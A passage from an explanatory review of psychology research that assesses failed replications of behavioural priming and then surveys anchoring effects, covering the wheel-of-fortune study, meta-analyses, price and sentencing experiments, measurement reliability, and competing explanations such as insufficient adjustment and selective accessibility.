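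To illustrate this, Sherman and Rivers took four tasks that work well when comparing the same person's responses across conditions. Two were lexical decision and the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour. The other two came from research on stereotypes. In both, people first see a Black or white face. They then classify an object as a gun or a tool in one task, and judge whether a blurred drawing of another person looks threatening in the other. All four tasks gave clear effects when Sherman and Rivers used every trial. When they kept only each person's first trial and compared groups, only the gun task reached significance (p = 0.048).

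A lexical decision experiment needs an estimated 17 participants for 80% power if everyone sees both kinds of prime, and 602 if it compares two groups. For the task with blurred faces, the estimates are 74 and 792.

The psychologist Rolf Zwaan reviewed an earlier version of the paper for a journal and published his review as *How to avoid more train wrecks* (2018). He agreed that researchers had paid too little attention to the difference in design, but said that throwing away nearly all the data was bound to destroy the effects. He wanted to see two other experiments, a semantic-priming study with separate groups and enough people, which he predicted would succeed, and a within-person behavioural-priming study. Sherman and Rivers answered that they had never claimed a within-person design was necessary or sufficient. They also thought Zwaan was defining "social priming" so that the tasks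 that work could never count.

In 2016 Payne, Brown-Iannuzzi and Loersch reported six experiments in which primes affected people's bets in a simulated blackjack game, with each person betting after different primes. These experiments are better evidence than most that a prime can influence a simple choice, but they give little support to the idea that a few words in a language test change how someone walks down a corridor several minutes later.

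The design explanation accounts well for the unreliability of the original studies, but large replications that compared groups have also failed. Sherman and Rivers acknowledge this, citing a study of religious reminders with 455 people and nine experiments with 1,325 people on whether thoughts of romance change spending. They consider the original romance finding most likely a false positive. They also accept, in *A Final Word on Train Wrecks* (2021), that publication bias and questionable research practices were real problems in the field. Their remaining disagreement with the critics is mostly about terminology and tone.

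### Does priming work only on people who care?

A more specific explanation is that a prime activates a goal, and a goal affects behaviour only if the person values it. Words about achievement should then help people who want to achieve and do little for others. In support of this, Weingarten and colleagues found larger effects when the goal mattered more to the participants.

This is a better kind of moderator because researchers can measure it in advance, but the evidence from the larger meta-analysis is thin. For primes that named a behaviour or a goal, raising the value of the goal made almost no difference. The average effect was 0.38 in ordinary conditions and 0.40 when researchers had raised the value. When the value was low, the effect reversed to −0.45, but only eight of the meta-analysis's 862 effects came from low-value conditions. Two further tests looked at how attainable the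 goal was and whether people had a chance to satisfy it before the measurement. Neither showed a significant difference between kinds of prime.

A convincing test would measure how much people value the goal, preregister the prediction and recruit a very large sample, because detecting a difference between two effects takes many more people than detecting a single effect.

### Is priming worse than the rest of psychology?

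Many published findings shrink when researchers repeat the study, so we should expect some replications to fail. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) provide a base rate in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. They drew papers at random from 54 journals and completed replications of 164 of them, with a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect. By the usual test of significance in the original direction, 49% of the papers replicated, both overall and in psychology. The median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10, or roughly from d = 0.5 to d = 0.2 for two equal groups. Tyner and colleagues note that some decline was inevitable because they selected only positive results.

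Albarracin and Dai's argument for priming is weaker if published effects in general are more than twice as large as their replications. They take the average effect of 0.35 as a sign of credibility because it is similar to the averages in other psychology meta-analyses, but those averages would probably be inflated too.

Behavioural priming has also replicated much less often than the 49% base rate. If each of the 52 independent replications had had that chance of success, all 52 failing would be practically impossible. The comparison is not quite fair, because the replicators may have picked priming findings they doubted, and many of those findings are older than the papers in the 2026 study, which date from 2009 to 2018. Neither difference seems large enough to reduce a success rate of about half to zero.

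## How far does an irrelevant number pull an estimate?

When people compare an unknown quantity with a number (the anchor), their estimate can move a long way toward it, even when the anchor was obviously chosen by chance. In two of the best-known experiments, replacing a low anchor with a high one raised the typical estimate by between a third and a half of the difference between the anchors. This is among the most reliable effects in psychology, but it seems to occur only when people consider the number as a possible answer. Numbers that are merely nearby, or appear too briefly to read, have little or no measurable effect.

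### The two-question procedure

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. After each spin, they asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel (the *comparative question*), and then what the percentage was (the *absolute question*). The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

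The wheel gives people no reason to treat the number as a hint. The comparative question makes them think about the number in relation to the quantity they are estimating. Chance decides who gets which anchor, so the experimenter can measure the effect without knowing the true answer. The method therefore also works for prices and prison sentences, which may have no true answer.

Many later experiments leave out the wheel and put the number in the comparative question, for example by asking whether the Rio Grande is longer or shorter than 5,000 miles. (It is 1,885 miles long.) This design is easier to run, but people may reasonably assume that the experimenter chose 5,000 for a reason. Some of the shift could be a sensible response to what looks like information.

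### The anchoring index

Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed a simple measure of the pull in 1995, the *anchoring index*. It is the difference between the median estimates divided by the difference between the anchors. For the wheel of fortune:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Here the estimates were a little over a third as far apart. Medians are better than averages for this purpose because one wild guess can distort an average.

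The index is easier to interpret than d, which also depends on how much people's estimates vary, but it has limits. Suppose anchors of 1 and 99 had produced medians of 22 and 50. The estimates would be further apart than before, 28 points instead of 20, but the index would fall to 28/98, or 0.29, because the anchors are much further apart. The index is therefore hard to compare between experiments with moderate anchors and experiments with extreme ones. It also makes no sense if the anchor and the estimate are in different units. And it does not show whether the high or the low anchor had the larger effect. Measuring that requires a third group that sees no number.

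### Thirty-six samples and 2,601 effects

The first Many Labs project, reported in Klein, Ratliff and colleagues' *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions in 36 samples: the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest, and the number of babies born in the United States each day. Anchoring was strong on all four, with effects ranging from about 1.2 standard deviations for the distance to 2.4 for the babies, all larger than the original estimate of 0.93. With an effect of 1.2, a randomly chosen person from the high-anchor group would give a larger estimate than a randomly chosen person from the low-anchor group about 80% of the time, and with an effect of 2.4, about 95% of the time.

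These figures are probably larger than a typical anchor would produce. Klein and colleagues used numbers that were clearly too large or too small. They also left out the comparative question and told people that the answer was above or below the number, for example that the distance was longer than 1,500 miles. Anyone who believed this had a good reason not to answer 1,000. The project is therefore strong evidence that anchoring replicates across laboratories, but weaker evidence about how far a truly irrelevant number pulls an estimate. Results differed little between laboratory and online participants, or between the United States and other countries.

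*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, the meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten, gives the broadest average. It contains 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average is g = 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). At that size, someone who considered the high anchor would give a larger estimate than someone who considered the low anchor about 72% of the time.

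The average also changes little when corrected for publication bias, according to *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the paper. In the largest meta-analysis of behavioural priming, by contrast, the result depended heavily on the correction method.

The effects vary widely. The meta-analysis gives an *I²* of 93.73%, which means that nearly all the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. *I²* is a proportion, so it does not directly show how far apart the true effects are. As a rough estimate, if a typical study had 100 people per group, the true effects would have a standard deviation of about 0.57, and the true effect in a new study would fall between about −0.3 and 1.9 in 95% of cases.

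That range is even wider than the one that made the average effect of behavioural priming such a poor guide. Unlike with priming, though, researchers can name a procedure that reliably produces anchoring, including when independent teams follow it. Researchers also have a fairly good idea of what weakens the effect.

### When the pull weakens

Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects, or none, in studies where the anchor was incidental, random or on a different dimension from the estimate. Telling people which side of the anchor the answer lay on, offering incentives and attempting correction were also associated with smaller effects.

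These comparisons between studies can mislead, because researchers who pay their participants may also differ in the questions they ask or the anchors they choose. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested many of the same conditions in a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people. Anchors had less effect when they were less *diagnostic*, meaning that they carried less information about the answer, and when the researchers tried to counteract the bias. They had more effect when they were more extreme and when people had to do another demanding mental task at the same time. People who felt they knew more about the subject shifted their estimates less.

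Incentives made little or no difference in this experiment, so the weaker effects in studies that paid people may have some other cause. The result isn't surprising for questions of fact, because someone who tries harder for money still may not know how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Knowing which side of the anchor the answer lay on also made little or no difference.

A random number, such as one from a wheel, does pull estimates, but less than a diagnostic anchor, which an expert might have supplied. At least part of the average effect of 0.825 therefore comes from people treating the anchor as a clue to the answer.

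### Numbers that nobody asks about

In 2008 Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported that a number could anchor an estimate even when people were not first asked to compare the two. In one of their studies, people thought an American football player was more likely to make a particular tackle in a playoff game if his shirt number was 94 than if it was 54. In others, people expected to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17, and predicted better sales in one region for a phone called the P97 than for one called the P17.

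This is the form of anchoring closest to behavioural priming, because the number is only part of the surroundings, and it has replicated about as poorly. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated the phone study as one of 28 replications, each given to about half of 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. The original effect was d = 0.30. The replication effect was d = 0.04 (confidence interval −0.01 to 0.09), according to *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

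*Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo, 2020) applied Critcher and Gilovich's method to price estimates. Three studies found no significant evidence that incidental anchors affected the estimates, whereas the standard procedure produced strong anchoring. This contrast makes the null result much more informative, as a similar contrast did for money and flag priming in the first Many Labs project. Shanks and colleagues concluded that anchoring occurs only when people have to think explicitly about the anchor. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* reached the same conclusion from an analysis of the published studies.

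#### Anchors too brief to read

If an anchor works only when people think about it, an anchor they cannot see should have no effect. Two published papers reported that it did. In 2005 Thomas Mussweiler and Birte Englich asked people to concentrate on a flickering string of letters for a minute before making an estimate. A number appeared in the string ten times for 33 milliseconds each, masked by symbols. People shown a high number gave higher estimates of Germany's average temperature in one study and of the price of a middle-class car in the other. Across both studies, with 76 people, the effect size was 0.69.

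A year later Marije Reitsma-van Rooijen and Dancker Daamen flashed the number 10 or 90 for 17 milliseconds and then asked how likely it was that a lung disease would return to India within a year. They found anchoring only among people they had told to answer quickly. Mussweiler and Englich had told people to take their time, so the two papers' findings conflict on when the effect should appear.

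Röseler, Schütz and colleagues, in *Evidence against subliminal anchoring* (2021), repeated both experiments with larger samples and preregistered plans. In the first, 165 people estimated the price of a car. Those shown €40,000 estimated €19,374 on average, and those shown €10,000 estimated €24,385. This difference was the opposite of what anchoring predicts and was not significant. The averages were very sensitive to a few extreme answers, including one of €300,000. Without the outliers, they were almost identical, at €20,764 and €21,100.

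In a test afterwards, participants were asked which number had appeared and were right on an average of 5.7 trials out of 10, significantly better than chance. Some of them could evidently see the anchors, so the experiment did not strictly test invisible ones. Seeing the anchors might strengthen the effect, but it may also make people feel manipulated and overcorrect. Röseler and colleagues designed their second study partly to address this second possibility.

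The replication used the 17-millisecond anchors with 170 people, about half of whom had to answer quickly. Without time pressure, the average estimate was 22% after the high anchor and 18% after the low one. With time pressure, the averages were 20% and 18%. If anything, the anchors had slightly more effect without time pressure, but neither difference was significant. The effect size under time pressure was 0.10, compared with 0.87 in the original study.

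These replications had limitations. Some people did the first experiment at home, and the pandemic forced the researchers to move part of the second online. The researchers also did not test whether the anchors in the second were invisible. The confidence interval for the two studies combined runs from −0.21 to 0.22, so a small effect remains possible. But the interval excludes 0.25, an effect the 2005 studies would have had only a one-in-three chance of detecting.

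The original results already gave some grounds for doubt. The probability of getting a difference at least as large by chance alone was 4.1% and 5.0% in Mussweiler and Englich's two studies, and 2.5% in the other paper. When an effect is real and the samples are large enough, most such figures fall well below 1%. Three results this close to the 5% threshold are more typical of chance findings or selective reporting.

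### Prices

An anchor might change how much people are willing to pay for something, as well as distort their guesses about facts. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students at MIT six products, including a computer keyboard and a bottle of wine. Each student wrote the last two digits of their social security number next to each product as if they were a price in dollars, said whether they would buy at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. The fifth of the students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest digits.

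The offers had consequences, because some students would have to buy. In a common method of this kind, the researcher draws a price at random, and people whose stated maximum is higher buy at the drawn price. Overstating the maximum therefore risks paying too much, and understating it risks missing a bargain. The students also broadly agreed on which products were worth more, for example valuing the better wine above the ordinary one. Their ranking looked like a stable preference, but how much they offered overall seemed to depend on an arbitrary number.

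That is a serious challenge to economics, which usually treats willingness to pay as an expression of what people want. But *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019) describes the replications for product values as inconsistent, and notes that Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis failed to reproduce the 2003 experiment directly. In the pooled studies, anchors affect prices less than estimates of fact, such as the length of a river. One might expect the opposite because, as the paper points out, pricing tasks have no correct answer.

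Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, in *Anchoring in Economics*, published in 2021, pooled 53 studies from 24 articles in which people said how much they would pay for something or accept for it. The average correlation between the anchor and the stated value was 0.27, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.34. This corresponds to about 0.55 standard deviations for two equal groups, or two-thirds of the general average. Earlier studies tended to find larger effects than later ones. The size of the effect also depended on the source of the number:

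| Anchor | Studies | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Openly random, such as digits of a social security number | 23 | 0.21 |
| Fixed, with no explanation | 20 | 0.28 |
| Some relevance to the item, such as a price that someone else paid | 10 | 0.42 |

As with questions of fact, an anchor works better if people have some reason to take it seriously. In six studies that used anchors on a different scale from the price, such as the number in a restaurant's name or a tax rate, the average correlation was only 0.14, and the confidence interval just included zero.

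The correlation of 0.21 for openly random numbers is still not negligible. It may be slightly too high, because small studies with small effects seem to be missing from the pool, although a statistical test for this gap was not significant.

It is less clear whether the effect survives when people spend real money. In Li and colleagues' data, the average correlation was 0.31 when all choices were hypothetical, 0.24 when there was a chance that a choice would count, and 0.16 when every participant made at least one real choice. Once they allowed for other differences between the studies, incentives no longer had a clear effect. But the experiments in *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*, published in 2022, reached the conclusion in the title. Making people spend their own money is different from paying them for accuracy. A buyer about to spend $56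 has a reason to ask whether the keyboard is worth it, and usually has some idea of the answer.

The first number in a negotiation is rarely irrelevant, because it gives the other side information about what the person proposing it wants. Townson (2019), in *The Anchoring Effect*, cites a meta-analysis of 16 negotiation studies that found a correlation of 0.49 between the opening number and the final outcome. Because the opening number carries this information, a strong correlation is not in itself a sign of bias.

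### Prison sentences and damages

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack reported in 2006 that a roll of the dice could change the prison sentence that legal professionals gave. German legal professionals read a detailed account of a woman accused of shoplifting, then rolled a pair of dice that the researchers had loaded to total either 3 or 9. They said whether her sentence should be longer or shorter than that number of months, and then gave a sentence. Those who rolled a 3 gave about five months on average, and those who rolled a 9 gave about eight. The anchoring index, calculated from averages instead of medians, is (8 − 5)/(9 − 3), or 0.5.

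Popular accounts usually call the participants judges, but the article's term is the broader "legal professionals". In another of its experiments, as Townson describes it, experienced prosecutors and judges read about a rape case and shifted their sentences toward an anchor. All the participants were responding to written summaries for a researcher. They had not heard witnesses, did not have to justify a sentence to a higher court, and were not sending anyone to prison. The experiment shows that legal training does not make people immune to a number they know to be random, but not that real sentences vary by 60% with chance numbers.

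Townson pooled 84 anchoring effects for a doctoral dissertation and found an average correlation of 0.40. For the 34 effects from legal settings it was 0.36, or about 0.77 standard deviations. Experts showed somewhat larger effects than non-experts. In a 1987 study by Northcraft and Neale, a property's listing price influenced estate agents as strongly as it influenced students.

This seems to contradict the metastudy, where people who felt knowledgeable shifted less, but the two findings concern somewhat different kinds of knowledge. Someone who knows roughly how high Everest is can fall back on that figure, while a judge who knows the law still has no single correct sentence to remember. Townson also compares experts and students across different studies, so their cases and anchors may have differed.

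The 2021 meta-analysis of legal anchoring by Bystranowski and colleagues covered experiments on judges' and jurors' decisions from the previous 30 years. According to Palo Alto University's summary, anchors do affect legal decisions, and the strength of the effect seems to depend on features of the situation. One plausible feature is how meaningful the anchor is, because more meaningful anchors had significantly stronger effects in Townson's legal studies. In research on damages, for instance, a figure equal to thirty years of average income may move jurors more than the same figure described as the cost of renovating the courtroom.

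Many numbers in real courts are meaningful. In one study by Englich, the sentence a prosecutor requested influenced even the sentence that defence lawyers proposed. Legislators sometimes cap damages to prevent extreme awards, but experiments by Robbennolt and Studebaker suggest that the cap can become an anchor and push awards up. It is hard to call the influence of a prosecutor's request an error, because the request may reflect a careful reading of the case. A dice roll contains no information about the case, so the dice experiment avoids this problem, but for the same reason it is unrepresentative of what happens in court.

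### Who is most easily pulled?

Psychologists have looked for links between how easily a person is anchored and their intelligence, personality and narcissism, but the results contradict one another. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, argue that the measurements are the problem.

A common score compares how far a person moved from the anchor with how far they should have moved:

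score = (estimate − anchor) / (true value − anchor)

A score of 0 means the person stayed at the anchor, and 1 means they reached the true value. The Rio Grande is 1,885 miles long, so someone who considers 5,000 miles and then estimates 3,000 scores (3,000 − 5,000)/(1,885 − 5,000), or 0.64.

If susceptibility to anchoring is a stable trait, a person who stays close to the anchor on one question should tend to do so on others. Röseler and colleagues collected data from 41 studies with 9,825 people and calculated the correlation between people's scores on different questions, using four versions of the score. The average correlation was about 0.13. The typical study had six questions, and at that correlation their total has a reliability of only about 0.46. If the questions measured one trait, researchers would need about 28 of them to reach 0.80, a common standard for comparing people.

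A few studies found much more consistent scores, but those scores probably measured something other than susceptibility to anchoring. If every anchor in a study is too high, a person who habitually guesses large numbers will stay near the anchor on every question and look consistently susceptible, even if the anchors had no influence on them. Röseler and colleagues found this pattern in the data. Studies with consistent scores also tended to show a strong link between those scores and the size of people's estimates. In the most consistent study, with a correlation of 0.93, people saw one anchor and then said what they would pay for three hotels, which is close to answering the same question three times.

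In another method, people give an estimate, receive advice, and then give a revised estimate. This produces consistent scores, but a person's first answer may also act as an anchor. Someone who ignores the advice could be resisting its influence or staying anchored to their own first answer, so the score measures how much weight people give to others' advice, not how susceptible they are to anchors.

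As with semantic priming, low reliability does not make the average effect doubtful, since people may differ very little in their susceptibility. Susceptibility might also change from hour to hour, or depend on what a person knows about each topic. The data cannot separate these possibilities, and the task makes them hard to separate. Measuring one person's shift directly would mean asking them the same question after a low anchor and again after a high one, but they would remember their first answer.

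## Why do anchors work?

Psychologists still disagree about why anchors work. The two best-known explanations are that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, and that comparing something with the anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor. Both have failed important tests. Newer explanations fit only some of the evidence, and several mechanisms may contribute.

Estimating the length of the Mississippi, which is roughly 2,350 miles, shows how the explanations differ. Suppose Anna and Ben don't know the length. Anna considers whether it is more or less than 3,000 miles and then estimates 2,500, while Ben considers 200 miles and estimates 1,000. This example is invented, but *What have I just done?* cites a 1995 experiment by Jacowitz and Kahneman in which people gave longer estimates for the river after considering 2,000 miles than after considering 70.

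### Stopping too early

Tversky and Kahneman suggested in 1974 that people use the anchor as a starting point. Anna starts at 3,000 miles, decides this is too long, and moves down until the length seems plausible. Ben moves up from 200 in the same way. If both would accept anything from 1,000 to 2,500 miles, Anna stops at 2,500 and Ben at 1,000, although they know the same things about the river. Psychologists call this *insufficient adjustment*.

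This explanation does not easily account for the effect of anchors that are already plausible. *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (Strack and Mussweiler, 1997) cites Northcraft and Neale's study of house prices, in which the listing prices ranged from $65,900 to $83,900 for a house actually listed at $74,900. People had little reason to adjust from any of these prices, but their estimates still followed the one they saw.

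One response was to limit the adjustment theory to anchors that people think of themselves, as Epley and Gilovich (2001) proposed in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*. Someone who wonders when vodka freezes may start from 0 °C, the freezing point of water, and adjust downward because they know vodka freezes below that. When participants described their thinking, they mentioned adjustment only from self-generated anchors. *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) reported that these adjustments tend to fall short, and *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) attributed this to people stopping once they reach a plausible value.

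Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The effect of accuracy motivation on anchoring and adjustment*, argued that people also adjust from anchors an experimenter provides, but that this is hard to detect because they often don't know which direction to adjust in. If Anna has no idea whether the river is longer than 3,000 miles, thinking harder could raise her estimate as easily as lower it, and these changes would cancel out in a group average. On this view, the distinction between self-generated and provided anchors is not fundamental.

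#### Tests with a time limit

If people need time to move away from the anchor, hurrying them should leave their estimates closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, put this into a formula:

distance moved after t seconds = ⌊t / pause⌋ × jump, up to a maximum number of jumps

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Suppose Anna lowers her estimate by 100 miles every two seconds and makes at most five jumps. After ten seconds she reaches 2,500 miles, and extra time makes no difference. If she has to answer after five seconds, she has made only two jumps and says 2,800. Time pressure should therefore strengthen anchoring.

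Earlier tests of this prediction had given mixed results, and none of them was preregistered. Röseler and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 898 people in total, using provided anchors throughout:

| Task | People | Time allowed | Did answers move toward the anchor? | Did less time strengthen the pull? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the lengths of rivers | 180 | Two minutes for 30 rivers, or no limit | Yes | No |
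| Marking distances between cities on a line | 290 | 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds each | No, mostly away from it | No |
| Choosing between two counts of the letter "b" in a grid | 60 | One second, or no limit | No | No |
| General-knowledge questions | 368 | Seven seconds each, or no limit | Yes | No |

In the river experiment, the anchors were twice or half the true length, and people knew whether the answer was above or below the anchor. Rivers with high and low anchors had the same average length, but people's estimates were higher for those with high anchors, by 1,629 kilometres under time pressure and 1,507 without it. These two gaps did not differ significantly. People under time pressure took about half as long and reported feeling more time pressure, but did not report hurrying more. Across all four experiments, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02,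 with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

This is good evidence against a large effect of time pressure, but weaker than one would expect from 898 people. Two of the experiments, with 350 people between them, did not produce ordinary anchoring, so they could hardly show that a time limit strengthens it. In the general-knowledge experiment, the researchers dropped 52 people who missed the seven-second limit, which may have left unusually quick thinkers in the hurried group. People under pressure might also take the same steps faster. And nobody had to come up with their own anchor, so the experiments don't show whether people adjust when they do, as in estimating the freezing point of vodka.

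Röseler and colleagues conclude that psychologists should discard the current model, although they still think adjustment is the most promising idea. They suggest that people move their estimates back and forth, so more time does not always take them further from the anchor. That would fit their results, but a model that allows movement in either direction needs a new prediction that could be proved wrong.

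#### Is it efficient to stop early?

Adjusting takes time and effort, so stopping early might be sensible. Anna's first few jumps from 3,000 miles probably remove a lot of error, while later ones gain less because she is unsure of the answer anyway. At some point, the extra accuracy isn't worth the time and effort of another jump. Stopping there leaves her estimate too close to the anchor, but she has used her time well. Falk Lieder and his colleagues call this *resource-rational* adjustment.

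The theory predicts that people will rely more on the anchor when the penalty for taking time is high, and less when the penalty for errors is high. Lieder and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, reported the effect of time. Röseler and colleagues object that the task was so unlike an ordinary anchoring experiment that it is unclear whether it measured the same thing. Their own null results also count against the theory, though they used a deadline, which is not quite the same as a penalty for each second. The theory also has to explain why an efficient thinker would start from a random number produced by a wheel of fortune.

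According to *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018), people who are uncertain avoid extreme judgments, which may also partly explain why they adjust too little from an anchor. To Ben, who starts from 200 miles, an estimate of 2,350 looks extreme, so he may settle for a more moderate one. This would give people a reason to stop adjusting even when they have time to continue.

### Remembering facts that fit the anchor

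Strack and Mussweiler proposed the *selective accessibility* model, in which anchoring begins with the comparative question. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, Anna considers the possibility that it is 3,000 miles long. She may recall that it runs from the northern border of the United States to the southern one. Ben, considering 200 miles, may think only of the stretch through Louisiana. When the experimenter then asks for an estimate, these facts are still easy to recall, so Anna and Ben base their answers on different facts. The model applies the idea behind the effect of hostile words on judgments of "Donald" to facts that people have recalled themselves.

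The model predicts that an anchor will matter only when the facts it brings to mind are relevant to the estimate. In Strack and Mussweiler's first experiment, students judged whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than either 150 or 25 metres, and then estimated its height or its width. The average height estimates were 82.5 metres after the high anchor and 30 after the low one, while the average width estimates were 45 and 32. If the number alone were responsible, the width estimates should have shifted just as much. But the experiment had only 32 participants, split between the Gate and Cologne Cathedral and across four conditions. Frederick and Mochon later found, with a larger sample, that an anchor for one dimension did influence estimates of the other.

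A second experiment varied the place whose temperature students estimated. Students who considered whether the Antarctic winter was warmer or colder than −20 °C gave higher estimates for Antarctica than those who considered −50 °C (−39 against −52). When they estimated the temperature in Hawaii instead, the high anchor led to a slightly lower estimate (22.3 against 23.3). Strack and Mussweiler interpreted this as contrast, with students comparing Hawaii to the cold facts they had recalled about Antarctica. A one-degree difference is weak evidence for a theory, and the experiment again had only 32 students.

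#### Evidence from response times

The third experiment timed 67 students as they answered. If people have to think about the river itself to compare it with a plausible anchor, the comparison should be slow, but the estimate that follows should be quick because the relevant facts are already in mind. An implausible anchor such as 25,000 miles requires no such thought, since no river is that long. Students took about 7.2 seconds to answer the comparative question with a plausible anchor and 6.5 seconds with an implausible one. They then took about 4.4 seconds to give an estimate after a plausible anchor and 6.6 seconds after an implausible one. These times are converted from Strack and Mussweiler's logarithms.

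This result clearly resembles semantic priming, since thinking about something made a related response faster. But the implausible anchors produced at least as much anchoring as the plausible ones, although they supposedly brought few relevant facts to mind, so selective accessibility could at best explain anchoring with plausible numbers. For implausible anchors, Strack and Mussweiler suggested that people might adjust to the edge of the plausible range, or test that edge value further.

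#### The failed replications

In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments using a test from *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*. They chose it to detect selective accessibility and distinguish it from other mechanisms. None of the four gave evidence for the theory, and neither did a fifth experiment that used a different method. Anchoring itself was remarkably robust. FORRT's database lists no other replication of the original study.

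Röseler and colleagues say that these results, together with a 2021 paper by Štěpán Bahník, falsified the model. Harris and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the theoretical basis of some earlier tests is shaky, and they advise researchers to stop using them to test the model. If a test is a poor guide to the mechanism, a failed result cannot refute the mechanism, and earlier successful results on that test no longer support the model.

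Bahník tested the central claim more directly in *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*. After people had compared something with an anchor, he asked them to name an example from the same category. If comparing the Mississippi with 3,000 miles brings long rivers to mind, people should be more likely to name one. The anchors did not have this effect. The result does not rule out the model, because people might still recall facts about the Mississippi itself without thinking of other long rivers.

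Some evidence supports this account. In *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (2016), Bahník and Strack reasoned that an anchor should add nothing if the request for an estimate already brings the same information to mind, and reported that anchoring was weaker in that case. Strack and Mussweiler also suggested a test with practical value, in which people would say whether the river was shorter than both of two numbers, between them, or longer than both. This might lead people to consider more than one possibility, which should reduce the bias.

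### A different feeling for the numbers

On both accounts, Anna and Ben end up with different beliefs about the river, or at least settle on different lengths. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed instead in 2012 that the anchor may change only how people use the response scale, an effect they call *scale distortion*. After thinking about 200 miles, Ben finds that 1,000 miles sounds long. He pictures the same river as Anna but chooses a smaller number to describe it. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* gives the example of a giraffe, for which 1,000 pounds may seem a reasonable weight until one has thought about 15 pounds, and then it seems too heavy.

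The account is unusual because it explains assimilation through contrast. A small anchor makes the number 1,000 seem larger by contrast, so the estimate moves toward the anchor.

If the anchor distorts a scale, it should have no effect on a judgment that uses another scale. Frederick and Mochon found that people estimated a giraffe's weight in pounds as higher after estimating a blue whale's weight in pounds, but not after estimating it in tons. This is hard to explain if thinking about a whale makes people imagine a heavier giraffe. However, later experiments found that the effect does cross scales when people also have to compare the two animals, which scale distortion can't easily explain. People who had estimated a wolf's weight and said whether a giraffe was heavier gave lower estimates of the giraffe's height, about 16.5 feet compared with 19.8.

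The distortion should also fade when people consider other numbers on the same scale between the anchor and the estimate. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, people answered several other comparative questions on the same scale before giving the estimate, and the original anchor still affected it. Mussweiler reported in 2001 that an anchor could influence an estimate even a week later. Scale distortion probably explains some shifts in estimates, particularly when people judge one thing straight after another, but it looks like a poor general explanation of anchoring in the standard procedure.

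### Taking the number as a hint

Anna may reasonably take the 3,000 miles as a hint about the river's length. This fits the finding that anchors have more influence when they look informative, and taking anchors as hints probably contributes to the effect in many experiments. In Röseler and colleagues' general-knowledge experiment, for example, the anchors appeared as another participant's answers, and the researchers acknowledge that using them resembles taking advice.

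The hint does not seem to be the whole explanation, because numbers that carry no information also affect estimates. Strack and Mussweiler found anchoring even when they told participants that they had picked the values at random. They also used anchors that nobody could take as a serious suggestion. Students who considered whether the river Elbe was longer or shorter than 45,000 kilometres, more than the distance around the Earth, gave an average estimate of 10,125 kilometres. Those who considered 25 kilometres gave an average of 285. The true length is 1,165. A few enormous guesses may have produced much of the first average, but the study as a whole showed anchoring with implausible numbers.

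People might not believe that a number is random, even when an experimenter tells them it is. They have less reason to doubt it when they have watched a wheel spin, which may be why openly random anchors have a smaller effect, though they still have one.

### Is anchoring a kind of priming?

Strack and Mussweiler called anchoring "a special case of semantic priming". In their model, the comparative question is the prime, which makes some facts easier to recall, and the estimate is the target. Two other accounts are even closer to priming because they require no comparison. In *numeric priming*, the number comes to mind as a possible answer simply because the person has just seen it. In *magnitude priming*, which Oppenheimer, LeBoeuf and Brewer (2008) proposed, a large or small anchor brings the idea of largeness or smallness to mind. The anchor need not be a number, so drawing a long line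 could increase Ben's estimate of the river's length.

Insufficient adjustment is a search that ends early, scale distortion is a shift in what numbers seem to mean, and a hint works through an inference about the person asking. None of these makes anchoring a kind of priming in any useful sense.

The weakness of incidental anchors counts heavily against numeric and magnitude priming. If seeing a number were enough, an incidental anchor should work about as well as one in a question. The weak effects are consistent with selective accessibility, because people never compare an incidental anchor with the quantity, so no matching facts come to mind. But the evidence also suggests that if anchoring is a kind of priming, the prime has to be a question that makes people think about the quantity they are about to estimate.

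Anchoring is therefore a poor precedent for behavioural priming. Words about old age were supposed to change how fast people walked, but anchors often fail to carry over even from a question about a building's height to one about its width, and in some experiments from pounds to tons. The version of priming that best fits the incidental-anchor results also failed Harris and colleagues' tests, so it is quite possible that anchoring is not priming at all.

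### In what sense is anchoring unconscious?

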